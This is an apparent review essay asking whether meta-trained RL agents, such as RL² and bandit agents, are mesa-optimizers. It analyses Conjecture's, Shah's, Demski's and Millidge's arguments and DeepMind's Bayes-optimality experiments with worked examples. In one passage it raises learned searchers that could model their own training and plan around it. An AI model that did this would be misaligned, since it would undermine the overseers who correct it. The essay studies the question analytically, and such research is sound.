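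The two-step result is harder to explain away, since "model-based" often means planning with a model. But an agent could produce the same result by remembering which second-stage state has been giving rewards and choosing the action that usually leads there. Only the rewards change in this task, so training can store the link between actions and states in the weights. Like a planner, the agent would switch actions after a reward that followed an unlikely transition. Its prediction errors would also reflect the task's structure, because its value estimates would depend on which state it believed was giving rewards. Wang and colleagues ruled out one model-free explanation by looking at how choices depended on several previous trials, but a stored rule based on beliefs is a different explanation.

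### Why ordinary training might produce a learner

A stronger claim is that learners of this kind appear in most RL training, and not only when researchers set out to build them. Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), an essay from an AI safety company, gives four conditions under which an agent can learn an RL algorithm in its activations:

1. It receives observations that correlate with reward.
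2. It receives observations that correlate with its past actions.
3. It has a memory that lasts from one step to the next.
4. It trains on a distribution of tasks.

The first condition lets the agent learn to recognize when it is approaching something valuable. The second lets it also judge whether its own actions brought it there. That judgment requires some representation of the current task, since a state that is valuable in one task may be worthless in another. Memory lets the agent refine that representation over time. The fourth condition makes all this worth learning, because an agent that only ever faced one task could just memorize a sequence of actions.

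Conjecture argues that ordinary RL meets these conditions by default. In most games and robotics environments, the agent can see the results of its actions and the states that produce rewards. Bandits are an exception, which is why the 2016 agents received their last action and reward as inputs. Capable agents usually need memory because most useful environments are partly hidden. An agent with no internal memory can store information in the environment by leaving something in a state that it will observe later, although this is harder to learn.

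The fourth condition seems the least likely to hold when an agent trains on a single maze. Conjecture answers that a single maze is many tasks, because the agent may start from random positions, its memory may start in random states, and randomness in its own choices will bring it to the same place by different routes. The essay calls this argument "admittedly somewhat pedantic" and accepts that it blurs the boundary between RL² and merely adapting during a task.

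The blurring matters because an agent that starts at a random position and can see where it is has nothing to infer, so it can act well with a fixed rule from positions to moves. In meta-RL, by contrast, the task is hidden. The fourth condition therefore needs to require variation that the agent can't observe directly and that affects which action is best. A random starting position isn't enough to establish the essay's broader claim, but the claim is still plausible because many realistic environments have that kind of hidden variation.

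Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee success. Wang and colleagues adapted an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which a monkey repeatedly chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Their agent had to learn from a single choice which of two new images gave reward, then keep choosing that image for the rest of a six-trial block. All four conditions were met, but only 14 of 50 trained networks reached maximal performance. The others may have learned a weaker form of the same procedure. Still, the result counts against Conjecture's claim that RL² is "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings", at least if RL² means learning to adapt well.

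In its essay, Conjecture calls RL² a form of learned optimization but does not see RL² itself as the danger. It is concerned about agents that have learned to search or plan, which it expects to emerge as RL² agents get larger. It gives three reasons for this expectation and describes them all as weak. First, some agents with little built-in planning structure already behave as though they plan. Second, the prefrontal cortex is heavily involved in human planning and may itself be an RL² system. The third reason, which Conjecture finds the most convincing, is theoretical.

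### Does the Bayesian objective favor planning?

The theoretical argument starts from a formula that Conjecture takes from Ortega and colleagues. Written with a sum over tasks θ, it gives the probability of choosing action a after history h as

P(a | h) = Σ over θ of P(θ | h) × P(a is optimal | θ, h).

Conjecture describes this as the policy that an RL² agent learns to approximate, and suggests how a large agent might compute it. The agent could draw a few likely tasks from its belief and work out the best action for each, perhaps by predicting the consequences of several actions. It could then choose the action that works best across the sampled tasks, weighting each task by its likelihood. These steps resemble a planning algorithm, so by this argument the training objective pushes the network toward planning.

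But Ortega and colleagues derived this formula as the Thompson-sampling target for imitating an expert. It leaves out the value of information, and it isn't the target of a reward-trained agent such as RL² or the 2016 bandit agent of Wang and colleagues.

A small game shows how much difference this makes. A prize lies behind one of ten doors, each equally likely, and a note on the wall identifies the right door. The player has two moves and can use each to open a door or read the note. The prize is worth 1 if found on the first move and 0.9 if found on the second.

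An expert who already knows where the prize is never reads the note. The formula averages the choices of such experts, so it gives reading the note a probability of zero, no matter how uncertain the agent is. An agent that follows the formula opens a door at random and, if that fails, opens another, for an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. An agent that reads the note first and then opens the right door gets 0.9 every time.

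The last step of the sketch, in which the agent chooses the action that works best across possible tasks, differs slightly from the formula because it averages the values of actions rather than the experts' choices. It can still go wrong. Suppose the agent values an action in each possible task by assuming that it will act optimally for that task from then on. Opening a given door then appears to be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91, because in the nine tasks where the door is wrong, the agent imagines going straight to the right one next. Reading the note appears to be worth only 0.9. Because the agent assumes that its uncertainty will disappear without its doing anything to resolve it, it opens a door, which is really still worth only 0.19.

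A planner can avoid the mistake by making its imagined later choices depend only on what it would have observed by then. The algorithm in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* does this. It samples possible tasks from the belief, as in Conjecture's sketch, but runs them all through one search tree whose branches are histories. So planning by sampling is compatible with the reward objective, even though the quoted formula doesn't describe that objective.

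The correct equation in fact looks more like planning than the one Conjecture used. Write x for what the agent observes after taking action a, including a reward r. The highest expected return from history h has the same form as the value of a bandit player's belief:

V(h) = max over a of Σ over x of P(x | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, x)],

where P(x | h, a) averages the possible tasks' predictions over the agent's belief. The V on the right-hand side contains another maximization, which contains another, and so on until the episode ends. The best second action can therefore depend on what the first one reveals. In the door game, a player who had to fix both moves in advance would value reading the note and then opening door 4 at only 0.09, and would do better to open two doors. The note is worth reading because the player chooses the door afterwards.

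So Conjecture's argument is right that the best policy for a reward-trained agent is the solution to a problem with nested maximizations. But the agent need not perform those maximizations, just as the lookup program for bandits doesn't. In the door game, the whole solution is "read the note, then open the door it names". Training can find it by adjusting weights toward higher reward, without the training algorithm or the network working through the alternatives.

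Conjecture acknowledges a similar gap, noting that an agent might learn heuristics that approximate the whole sum in parallel instead of considering possible tasks one at a time. The equation gives no reason to expect one method over the other, so any pressure toward planning has to come from elsewhere, such as limits on what the network can store.

### When any in-context learner counts

Researchers who study transformers sometimes use "mesa-optimizer" more loosely. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, 2022) applies the term to transformers trained to learn new regression problems from examples in their input. The paper shows that one layer of a simplified transformer can reproduce a step of gradient descent, and that small trained transformers behave much as this construction predicts.

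The idea is easiest to see with one input number and one output number. The context contains pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, and the goal is to find a number w such that y is close to w × x. Start with w = 0 and take one step of gradient descent, with step size η, on half the sum of squared errors. The result is

w = η × (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …).

The prediction for a new input x is therefore η times the sum of each yᵢ multiplied by xᵢx. A linear attention layer, the simplified kind used in this construction, also adds up stored values, each multiplied by how well its key matches the current query. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is x, the two calculations are the same. With the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and η = 0.1, the first step gives w = 1.5. A second layer can take another step, to 2.25, and further layers bring w closer to the correct value of 3.

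This usage keeps a form of search, because successive layers improve a candidate value of w, but it drops the requirement that the network represent an objective. The network has to compute the update, but it does not have to compute the squared error or use it to rank candidates. An outside analyst can still identify the loss that the updates reduce. The search is also for a better predictor, whereas the safety concern is mainly about systems that search for actions or plans.

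In 2025, von Oswald and colleagues introduced MesaNet, a language model whose layers solve a regression problem over the context with a standard numerical method. It predicted text better than earlier recurrent designs but needed more computation at run time. MesaNet does optimize, but its designers wrote the optimization procedure and chose its objective, so it is not a mesa-optimizer in the sense used by Hubinger and colleagues, which requires that training found the optimizer. They describe TreeQN, an agent with a built-in tree search, as an optimizer "by design" for the same reason.

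Another result from 2025 shows why a mathematical equivalence between a network's activity and learning is weak evidence that training has produced an optimizer. Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google proved that context affects a transformer block in the same way as a small change to the block's weights. The core of the proof is that if the context changes a layer's input from u to v, and u isn't zero, some altered weight matrix would turn u into the output that the original matrix gives for v. This is true even of a network with random weights, which has learned nothing.

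The loosest usage applies "mesa-optimizer" to any network whose predictions improve as its context grows, which would include every large language model since GPT-3. This usage also drops the search requirement. For example, the ideal coin predictor qualifies, though it only counts heads and tails and divides. With a uniform prior over the coin's bias, its expected loss falls from 1 bit on the first toss to about 0.92 bits on the second, and approaches 0.72 bits as the tosses accumulate. An RL² agent that adapts successfully is a mesa-optimizer by definition in this sense, but the label no longer implies that it searches for anything or has an objective of its own.

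## The view that it is something weaker than internal search

Some researchers accept that agents like RL² learn within an episode but don't think this makes them mesa-optimizers. Some of them say only that the experiments can't show what happens inside the network, while others describe a kind of system that steers toward outcomes without searching.

### Why a good policy has to adapt

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2020 to the LessWrong post that presented the bandit results as an example of mesa-optimization. Shah thought the results followed from basic RL theory. A bandit policy has to depend on the history to score well, and RL training usually finds policies that score well. Anyone who knows both facts will expect the trained agent to explore at first and then settle on an arm, so seeing it do this gives them no reason to change their views.

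Shah compared the bandit agent to one that plays Pong. The Pong agent moves its paddle according to where the ball is, and nobody describes this as the emergence of a second learning algorithm. The bandit agent also responds to what it observes, but people call its response a learning algorithm because its observations include rewards and researchers have long written "learning algorithms" for bandits.

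Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let S be the hypothesis that the network searches when it acts. After someone sees the network adapt to new bandits, the odds on S should become

odds after = odds before × P(adapts | S) / P(adapts | not S).

A stored policy and a program that looks ahead both adapt to new bandits. If training succeeds, the probability of seeing this adaptation is close to 1 under either hypothesis, so observing it barely changes the odds between them.

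Shah accepted the phrase "learning algorithm" and agreed that the learning takes place in the network's activations, but objected to treating this as news about mesa-optimization. The post's author answered that several of the DeepMind researchers had published in machine learning and were still surprised. Shah conceded that their surprise was evidence against the claim that RL researchers would find the result obvious. Their surprise doesn't affect the argument about the odds, though, since a result can surprise people without favoring one explanation over another.

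The author also found it hard to see how the RL² maze agent could find its target so reliably without doing something that deserved to be called searching. But an agent can search a maze without searching through plans. A robot that keeps one hand on the wall will eventually find the exit of any maze whose walls are all connected, without ever comparing two routes. The maze agent does better than that, but we can't tell from its success alone how it chooses its route.

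Shah's last reply was about the definition of "search." If it covers anything that learns quickly, every generally intelligent system trained by deep RL will be a mesa-optimizer by definition, and neither the bandit results nor any other experiment could make this more or less likely. If it means a particular kind of algorithm in the weights, then good behavior in the training environment, as in the bandit results, can't establish that the algorithm is there.

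### Evidence about behavior

Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, pointed out that a simple rule might solve the DeepMind task in which the agent chooses between two images. Nine times out of ten, the agent picks the image that has given the most reward over the last ten steps, and otherwise it picks at random. An agent following this rule adapts to new images without evaluating possible actions against a goal.

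This rule is too crude to explain the bandit results. With two arms whose payouts are drawn uniformly, the better arm yields on average 1/3 of a reward more per pull. The rule chooses at random one time in ten, and half of those choices fall on the worse arm. The random choices alone therefore lose 1/60 of a reward per pull, or about 1.7 over 100 pulls, and the loss is as large at the end of the episode, when information is worthless, as at the beginning. But a more refined stored rule avoids this loss, so the failure of the example doesn't refute Wichers's point.

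Evan Hubinger also agreed that the results were not evidence about the models' internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues had called this line of research the closest to producing mesa-optimizers, but a training setup can be a promising place to look for them before anyone has found one there.

The 2018 experiments included some measurements from inside the networks, such as the activity of units that tracked volatility. These measurements rule out the simplest heuristics, but they are equally consistent with a refined stored rule and a comparison of alternatives.

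### Steering without searching

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, written in response to the 2019 definition of an optimizer, proposes a more detailed account of what an agent might be doing instead of searching. It argues that people use "optimization" for two different kinds of process.

In a selection process, the system can try any option in a set, get feedback on how good it is, and output the best one it has found. Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final output matters, so trying a bad option only wastes time. Training a neural network is a selection process over settings of the weights.

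A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, reads its sensors and adjusts its course, but it can't go back and try a different path. We can say it hit a small target only by comparing its path with others it might have taken.

Demski classifies the multi-armed bandit as a control problem because the result of every pull counts. It resembles a selection problem in that pulling an arm doesn't change how good any arm is. Every bandit agent is a controller under this classification, but some controllers have a selection process inside them. For example, a chess program has to play each game well at the first attempt, but it chooses each move by examining many possible ones.

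Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for systems that run a selection process. A thermostat may store its target temperature, which is something like a represented objective, but it doesn't search. A guided missile may have both a goal and a simple model of how its target moves, but if it computes its course from a formula, it still isn't an optimizer in the 2019 sense. Demski thought that systems start to look like agents before they meet this definition, though he didn't consider the definition wrong.

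In 2020 Demski applied the distinction to meta-trained agents. A mesa-controller is a learned system that steers toward outcomes without searching over options. Demski thought that learned searchers were probably the greater worry, since they could model their own training process and plan around it. But an agent that has learned an entire RL algorithm can adapt to unfamiliar situations and behave in new ways, which makes it more worrying than a simple controller such as a thermostat. *Selection vs Control* had already suggested that a controller might be severely misaligned without planning to deceive anyone.

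The line between adaptation of the Pong kind and a learned learning algorithm isn't obvious. Demski illustrated this with a system that forecasts the weather. If rain always lasts exactly two days, the system will learn to forecast rain after the first wet day, and few people would call that forecast learning. Now suppose that wet spells vary in length and become more likely to continue the longer they last. Suppose also that this pattern drifts, so that long spells are sometimes more likely to continue and sometimes less. With its weights frozen, the system must work out the current pattern from recent days, and its forecasts improve as it sees more of them. It then resembles a general-purpose learner, although no step added a new kind of mechanism.

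Demski still saw a blurred difference between learning a new task and locating the current task among those already known, but didn't claim to know which the DeepMind agents were doing. The basic two-armed bandit looks much more like locating a known task, because the agent only has to find out two payout probabilities, and training has covered their whole range.

Another commenter doubted that the distinction between search and control is very reassuring. People can solve many problems exactly with calculus and almost as well with a simple, carefully tuned estimate. Similarly, a system built entirely from control-like parts might come close to the results of a search.

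### Direct and amortized optimization

Beren Millidge, who worked at Conjecture, drew a related distinction that starts from statistics. Suppose x is some data and θ describes a candidate for the posterior distribution. A direct optimizer looks for the best θ after the data arrive:

θ*(x) = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)].

Here q is the candidate distribution, p is the probability model that q should match, and KL measures how far apart two distributions are. "Argmin" means the value that makes the expression smallest. When new data arrive, the whole minimization starts again.

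An amortized optimizer instead fits a function f, with adjustable parameters φ, to a dataset D of problems and their solutions:

φ* = argmin over φ of the average over D of L(θ*, f(x; φ)),

where L measures the error in the function's answer. This minimization happens once, during training. Afterwards the system answers a new problem by evaluating f(x; φ*).

Consider the example of a coin with a uniform prior over its bias that has landed heads three times and tails once. A direct optimizer would search through possible posterior distributions for the best match. An amortized optimizer would apply a learned function from tosses to posteriors. That function can be very simple here, because adding 1 to the number of heads and 1 to the number of tails gives the two parameters of the exact posterior, which is a beta distribution.

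In RL, Millidge's example of direct optimization is a planner that examines possible sequences of actions before each move. A policy trained by model-free RL is amortized. There is no dataset of correct solutions to train such a policy on, so the training algorithm uses rewards to estimate how to adjust it. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used trained networks to suggest promising moves and then ran a tree search to choose among them.

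A reader of Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", an essay that summarizes the distinction, complained that a "direct optimizer" sounded almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer. The complaint is largely right about the mechanism, since both terms describe a system that chooses its outputs by optimizing an objective as it runs. One difference is that a mesa-optimizer must come out of training, while engineers can build a direct optimizer by hand, as they did with AlphaGo's tree search. The new terms are also more specific about the alternative. Calling a system "not a mesa-optimizer" doesn't specify how it works, but an amortized policy is a learned function that generalizes from solutions found in training. Millidge and others draw conclusions about safety from that property.

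The essay treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum. That suits hybrids like AlphaGo, but it makes a yes-or-no question about mesa-optimization harder to ask.

Training could produce an amortized function that performs direct optimization internally, so Millidge's distinction doesn't settle what RL² contains. For some problems, this might be the best way to get the right answer. Millidge thought current architectures made it difficult, because a single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps and tree search needs to repeat steps many times. Critics replied that nobody knows what kinds of optimization can fit into a single pass. The obstacle is also smaller for agents with memory, which can carry unfinished calculations from one pass to the next. But a bandit agent has to choose an arm after every pass, so it can't compute for longer before a difficult choice.

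### Four machines at the same bandit

These distinctions are easier to judge when the mechanism is known. Suppose a two-armed bandit game has three pulls left. One arm pays 1 with a known probability of 0.58. The other is untried, and its payout probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Four simple machines could play this game.

The table player counts the unknown arm's wins and losses and looks up a stored threshold. It pulls the unknown arm if the known arm pays less than the threshold. For an untried arm with three pulls left, the threshold is 13/22, or about 0.591. The known arm pays 0.58, so the player tries the unknown arm. After a win the threshold is 0.7, so it stays with the unknown arm, and after a loss it is 0.375, so it switches to the known one.

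The sampler uses Thompson sampling. It draws a payout probability from its belief about the unknown arm and compares it with 0.58, so it tries that arm first with probability 0.42.

The planner stores no thresholds. It tracks the belief and works backwards from the last pull each time it has to choose. The unknown arm is worth 0.5 on the first pull. After a win, the best continuation is worth 1.36 over the other two pulls, and after a loss it is worth 1.16, so starting with the unknown arm is worth

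0.5 + 0.5 × 1.36 + 0.5 × 1.16 = 1.76.

Starting with the known arm is worth 1.74. The planner therefore tries the unknown arm.

The updater keeps an estimate of the unknown arm's value, starting at 0.5. After each pull of that arm, it computes the prediction error (the reward minus the estimate) and moves the estimate part of the way toward the reward. It pulls the arm with the higher value, except that one time in ten it pulls the other. It therefore has a 0.1 chance of trying the unknown arm first.

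| Machine | Chance of trying the unknown arm first | Does it search when it acts? | Does it represent an objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table player | 1 | No | No |
| Sampler | 0.42 | Only by comparing two payouts | Payout in one sampled task |
| Planner | 1 | Yes | Expected total reward |
| Updater | 0.1 | Depends on whether correcting an estimate counts | At most, accurate prediction |

The planner meets both of the 2019 requirements. It generates possible actions, works out what could follow from each, and ranks them by a quantity it computes. The table player meets neither requirement, and Hubinger and colleagues write that a model which learns the right output for each input separately "will never be a mesa-optimizer". Optimization produced the table player's thresholds, as it produces the shape of a bottle cap.

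Yet the table player and the planner always make the same choices, as do the lookup and look-ahead programs for the two-armed bandit. A training process that selects on reward alone therefore favors neither. An observer can tell the table player and the planner from the sampler and the updater by their choices, but that comparison measures only how close each machine is to Bayes-optimal play, and the planner, which is the optimizer, is exactly as close as the table player.

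The two machines also need much the same calculation, but at different times. In a game of 100 pulls with one known arm, the table needs 5,050 thresholds. A Bayes-optimal player who leaves the unknown arm never returns to it, so the only relevant histories are those in which every pull so far has been on that arm. The planner has to work through the same 5,050 situations before its first pull. If it stored the results and looked them up on the remaining 99 pulls, it would search once and then play from a table for the rest of the episode. The 2019 definition classifies whole systems, but in this case it seems more accurate to ask whether the agent is searching at a given moment.

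The sampler is harder to classify. It does compare the arms by a represented standard, the reward each would give if the sampled task were the real one. If that makes it an optimizer, its mesa-objective already differs from the base objective during training, because the base objective is expected reward over the whole episode, which includes the value of useful information. Acting optimally for the sampled task takes one comparison in a bandit, but in a maze it requires a route to the sampled goal, which the agent might find by planning or by following a stored policy. "Thompson sampling" therefore describes how an agent chooses a task to act on, but not whether it searches for the action.

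### Correcting estimates and reweighting hypotheses

The updater is the machine that most resembles the "second RL procedure" of the 2016 experiments. It learns from prediction errors, as dopamine-based theories say the brain does. It also arguably searches, because its correction is a step of gradient descent on half the squared prediction error, and for Hubinger and colleagues, optimizers include learning algorithms that improve parameters against an objective.

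The trouble with this argument is that the updater's arithmetic can be identical to counting. Suppose that after n earlier pulls of the unknown arm, it corrects its estimate by a fraction 1/(n + 3) of the error. Starting from 1/2, a win produces an error of 1/2 and a correction of 1/6, so the estimate becomes 2/3. A loss then produces an error of −2/3 and a correction of −1/6, which brings the estimate back to 1/2. These are the values that the Bayesian formula, (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2), gives for the same outcomes, and the match holds for every sequence of wins and losses:

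[(n + 2) × old estimate + reward] / (n + 3) = old estimate + (reward − old estimate) / (n + 3).

The left side updates an average using counts, and the right side updates it using a prediction error. Anyone who says that the right side performs a search needs to explain why the left side doesn't. Under the 2019 definition, two programs with the same outputs can differ in whether they count as optimizers, but here the only difference is how one line of arithmetic is written. With a fixed step size, the updater would no longer match the formula, because it would give more weight to recent outcomes. That would change what it estimates but would not make it any more of a search.

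Even on the generous reading, the updater searches only for accurate predictions. It chooses its arm by a separate rule, which compares two numbers and sometimes takes the lower one. Finding such an updater in a trained network would confirm that the network had learned an RL procedure, but not that it searches for actions or plans that score well.

There is a stronger case for calling the reweighting of hypotheses search. Suppose a machine considers only three possible win probabilities for an arm, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and starts with equal weights. After a win, it multiplies each weight by the corresponding win probability and rescales, giving 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. After a second win, the weights are about 0.04, 0.27 and 0.69. The machine has explicit candidates, scores each against the evidence, and shifts weight toward those that score well, much as natural selection shifts a population toward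 fitter variants.

But the agent never has to pick one hypothesis, because it can average the predictions of all three. The scores measure how well each hypothesis fits the evidence, not how desirable the outcome would be. With a uniform prior over every possible payout, the agent doesn't need a list of hypotheses, since adding 1 to the count of wins has the same effect as reweighting all of them. Belief updating could be part of a mesa-optimizer, as it is in the planner, but without a further step that compares actions, it's better described as inference.

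That leaves the single maximization over two arms. The 2019 definition, read literally, seems to include it, because the arms are possible outputs and the machine picks the one with the higher score. The same problem arises with DQN, an RL method in which a network estimates the value of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. One of the 2019 paper's co-authors was unsure whether DQN agents should count as optimizers, since they take a maximum over something that represents their objective. Agents trained to output action probabilities directly have no such step built in.

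If one comparison is enough to make a system an optimizer, the definition is too broad. The table player would qualify because it picks the higher of two numbers, pulling the unknown arm when its threshold is higher than 0.58. So would any network that ends by choosing its highest-scoring output.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to measure the difference in degree. They describe optimization power as the number of times an optimizer halves the space of possibilities, with each halving counting as one bit. Choosing between two arms takes at most one bit. The example game has 42 possible plans over three pulls, if a plan can specify a different next move after a win and after a loss on the unknown arm. Finding the best plan takes about 5.4 bits, and the planner does this before its first pull. The table player follows the same plan, but whoever computed its thresholds selected that plan.

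The bits don't provide a natural cutoff, and a planner with one pull left has no more options to select from than the sampler does. But they do point to a difference in where the scores come from. When the planner gives the unknown arm a score of 1.76, it has just compared what it could do after a win and after a loss. The table player looks up a score that already reflects those comparisons. A trained network might have either kind of score in its hidden state just before it acts.

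## Whether hidden states track Bayesian beliefs

A table player and a planner both need a running count of wins and losses, so finding such a count inside a trained network would not show which of the two the network resembles. The finding would still support one part of the Bayesian account, that training gives the network a memory that works like a belief. The main test of that claim is *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, which Vladimir Mikulik wrote with colleagues at DeepMind, including Pedro Ortega, lead author of the theory under test. Mikulik also co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

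### Fourteen tasks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues chose tasks for which they could write down an ideal agent. Ten only require the network to make predictions: three use coins, three use three-sided dice, two use waiting times from an exponential distribution, and two use noisy measurements from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Tasks of the same type differ mainly in their priors. For example, one coin task draws the bias uniformly, while another mostly draws coins that favor one particular side. The other four tasks are two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with Gaussian rewards. Every episode lasts 20 steps.

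The networks were LSTMs, a standard recurrent design. Their memory held 64 numbers in the prediction tasks and 512 in the bandits, whereas the ideal agents need only two to four. The team trained ten networks for each task, each from different random starting weights, for 10 million steps in the prediction tasks and 100 million in the bandits.

To compare predictions, they fed the same observations to both agents and calculated

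d = average over episodes of Σ over steps of KL(ideal prediction ‖ network's prediction).

The KL divergence is zero only when the network's prediction matches the ideal one. If the ideal probability of heads is 2/3 and the network gives 1/2, that step adds about 0.057 to the episode's total. On the uniform coin, the total was 3.178 for untrained networks and 0.006 for trained ones, so the trained networks' predictions were almost identical to the ideal ones.

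Bandits need a different measure because several policies can be optimal. When both arms have the same prior, for instance, the first pull can go to either one. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared only average rewards. In the bandit with uniform priors, the gap between the network and the ideal player fell from 0.109 to 0.005. These figures seem to be averages per pull, since random play loses about 0.11 per pull in this game. The ten networks behaved differently early in training but much the same by the end, as the theory predicts.

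A small reward gap is weaker evidence than a small KL divergence, because different choices can earn similar rewards. In the two-pull game with a known arm at 0.55, a greedy player never tries the unknown arm but loses only 0.008 in expected reward.

### Approximate simulation

For the comparison of internal states, Mikulik and colleagues adapted an idea from theoretical computer science. A state machine M simulates a state machine N if some map φ from N's states to M's states meets two conditions:

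- whenever an input takes N from state s to state s′, the same input takes M from φ(s) to φ(s′);
- for every input, N in state s and M in state φ(s) give the same output.

If each machine simulates the other, they are computationally equivalent.

One machine can simulate another without the reverse being true. Suppose two coin predictors both predict perfectly, but one stores the counts of heads and tails, while the other stores the full list of tosses and counts them each time it predicts. The counting machine simulates the list machine, since φ can turn any list into its counts. But the list machine doesn't simulate the counting machine, because φ would have to map the state "two heads, one tail" to heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads at once.

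Exact matches are too much to ask of neural networks, so the team tested for approximate simulation:

1. They ran both agents on the same inputs. In the bandits, the trained network chose the arms and the ideal player received the same pulls and rewards.
2. They reduced the network's state to its leading principal components, which are the directions in which it varies most. They kept as many components as the ideal agent's state has numbers, and rescaled each to the same variance.
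3. Using 500 episodes, they fitted φ, itself a small neural network with three hidden layers, to map one agent's states onto the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, they measured the error in the mapped states and the difference between the original agent's outputs and those of the other agent when placed in the mapped states.

The results below are medians over the ten networks, for the coin and the bandit with uniform priors. Differences in output and behavior are KL divergences for the coin and reward gaps for the bandit.

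| Measure | Coin, untrained | Coin, trained | Bandit, untrained | Bandit, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in behavior | 3.178 | 0.006 | 0.109 | 0.005 |
| Network to ideal agent: state error | 0.343 | 0.031 | 0.036 | 0.023 |
| Network to ideal agent: output difference | 0.162 | 0.0006 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Ideal agent to network: state error | 0.209 | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| Ideal agent to network: output difference | 0.152 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.104 |

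A map that always output the average state would have an error of about 1, so an error of 0.031 means that φ misses roughly 3% of the variation. For the trained networks, mapping to the ideal agent works well on both measures, which means that the ideal agent simulates the trained network. The reverse mapping often fails, and in the bandit it fails badly. When the experimenters mapped the ideal agent's state to a network state, the network's choices from that state were off by 0.104, almost as much as an untrained network's own play.

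Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the trained networks resemble the list machine. The ideal predictor reaches the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may reach two different states, and no map from the ideal state could then produce both. If so, the failure doesn't count against the Bayesian account, which doesn't require the network to reach the same state after equivalent histories.

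The bandit figures are also consistent with another explanation, though. φ predicts the network's four leading components from the ideal player's state with an error of only 0.021, so the mismatch must lie mostly in the remaining 508, which the procedure sets to their average values. The failure could occur because those components record the order of past outcomes, as the earlier explanation requires, or because they carry something the network needs to choose an arm.

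The successful direction is also less informative than it looks. If φ recovers the right belief from the network's state, the ideal agent will produce the ideal output from that belief, so comparing this output with the network's own measures behavior a second time. The bandit figures fit this, with 0.109 and 0.114 before training and 0.005 and 0.002 after it. The successful direction does add the state error, which shows whether someone can read the belief off the network's leading components.

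### What an untrained network already contains

In the bandit tasks, the belief can be read from an untrained network nearly as well as from a trained one. In one win-or-lose bandit, the state error was 0.036 before training and 0.023 after. In the other, training raised the error slightly, from 0.028 to 0.040.

Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large recurrent network with random weights tends to reach a different state after every different history, so its state already identifies the history. A single number can also identify a history. Let h start at 0, and after each toss halve it, then add 1 for heads or subtract 1 for tails. Heads-tails-heads gives 0.75, tails-heads-heads gives 1.25 and heads-heads-tails gives −0.25. No two sequences of tosses, of any length, give the same value. A sufficiently flexible φ could learn to map all three values to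 two heads and one tail, but the counting would then take place in φ rather than in h.

A NeurIPS reviewer had a related concern and could not tell whether the structural findings came from the agents or from the neural network used as φ. The authors replied that φ sees only a few principal components, and that it cannot map one state to two, however flexible it is. The second point explains why the reverse mapping can fail, but it doesn't address the concern about the direction that succeeds, where φ's flexibility helps.

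Reducing the state to a few components is also less of a safeguard than it seems, because these networks' states were already compact before training. On the uniform coin, the two leading components captured 98% of the variance in the network's state before training and 94% after it. Across all fourteen tasks, the range was 93–98% before and 88–97% after.

These objections weaken the coin result less than the bandit result. Untrained coin predictors, tested by the same procedure with an equally flexible φ, had a state error of 0.343, about eleven times that of the trained ones. Training moved information about the counts into the leading components. The comparison of states gives little evidence that training organized the bandit agents' memory around a belief.

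Another way to separate training from the reservoir effect is to look at which information a network keeps. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the values of actions in environments where the agent sees only part of the current state. During training they repeatedly estimated the mutual information between the hidden state X and the correct belief Y,

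I(X; Y) = KL[p(x, y) ‖ p(x) p(y)],

which is zero if the two are independent and grows as either reveals more about the other. In small mazes they computed the belief exactly with Bayes' rule. In environments with continuous positions they approximated it with a cloud of sample states.

The mutual information rose during training for the parts of the state that mattered for good decisions and fell for the parts that didn't. A pure reservoir would keep information about both. Architectures that reached higher mutual information also earned higher returns. These results are better evidence of learning than a single decoding score from a finished network. However, the histories came from the agent's current policy, so the mix of beliefs also changed during training, which may explain some of the rise or fall. The beliefs were also about the current state of one environment, rather than about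 which task the agent was in.

### Whether the reference player is exactly optimal

The ideal bandit players used Gittins indices, which are guaranteed to be optimal only in an endless game where each reward counts for a fixed fraction of the one before. These episodes end after 20 pulls, so the guarantee does not apply.

A version of the index that accounts for the number of remaining pulls isn't exactly Bayes-optimal either. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a counterexample with Gaussian rewards and two pulls left. One arm has an estimated mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other has a variance of 1/2. The index strategy chooses the second arm once that arm's estimated mean exceeds about 0.082, but the Bayes-optimal strategy chooses it only above about 0.116.

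Mikulik and colleagues don't specify which version of the Gittins index they used. For the calculation, they cite a paper by Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey on an unrelated subject. They probably meant James Edwards's *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (2019), which covers the same two kinds of reward and computes the infinite-horizon index. With their discount factor of 0.95, that index would give about 36% of its total weight to pulls after the 20th, even though there are only 20 pulls.

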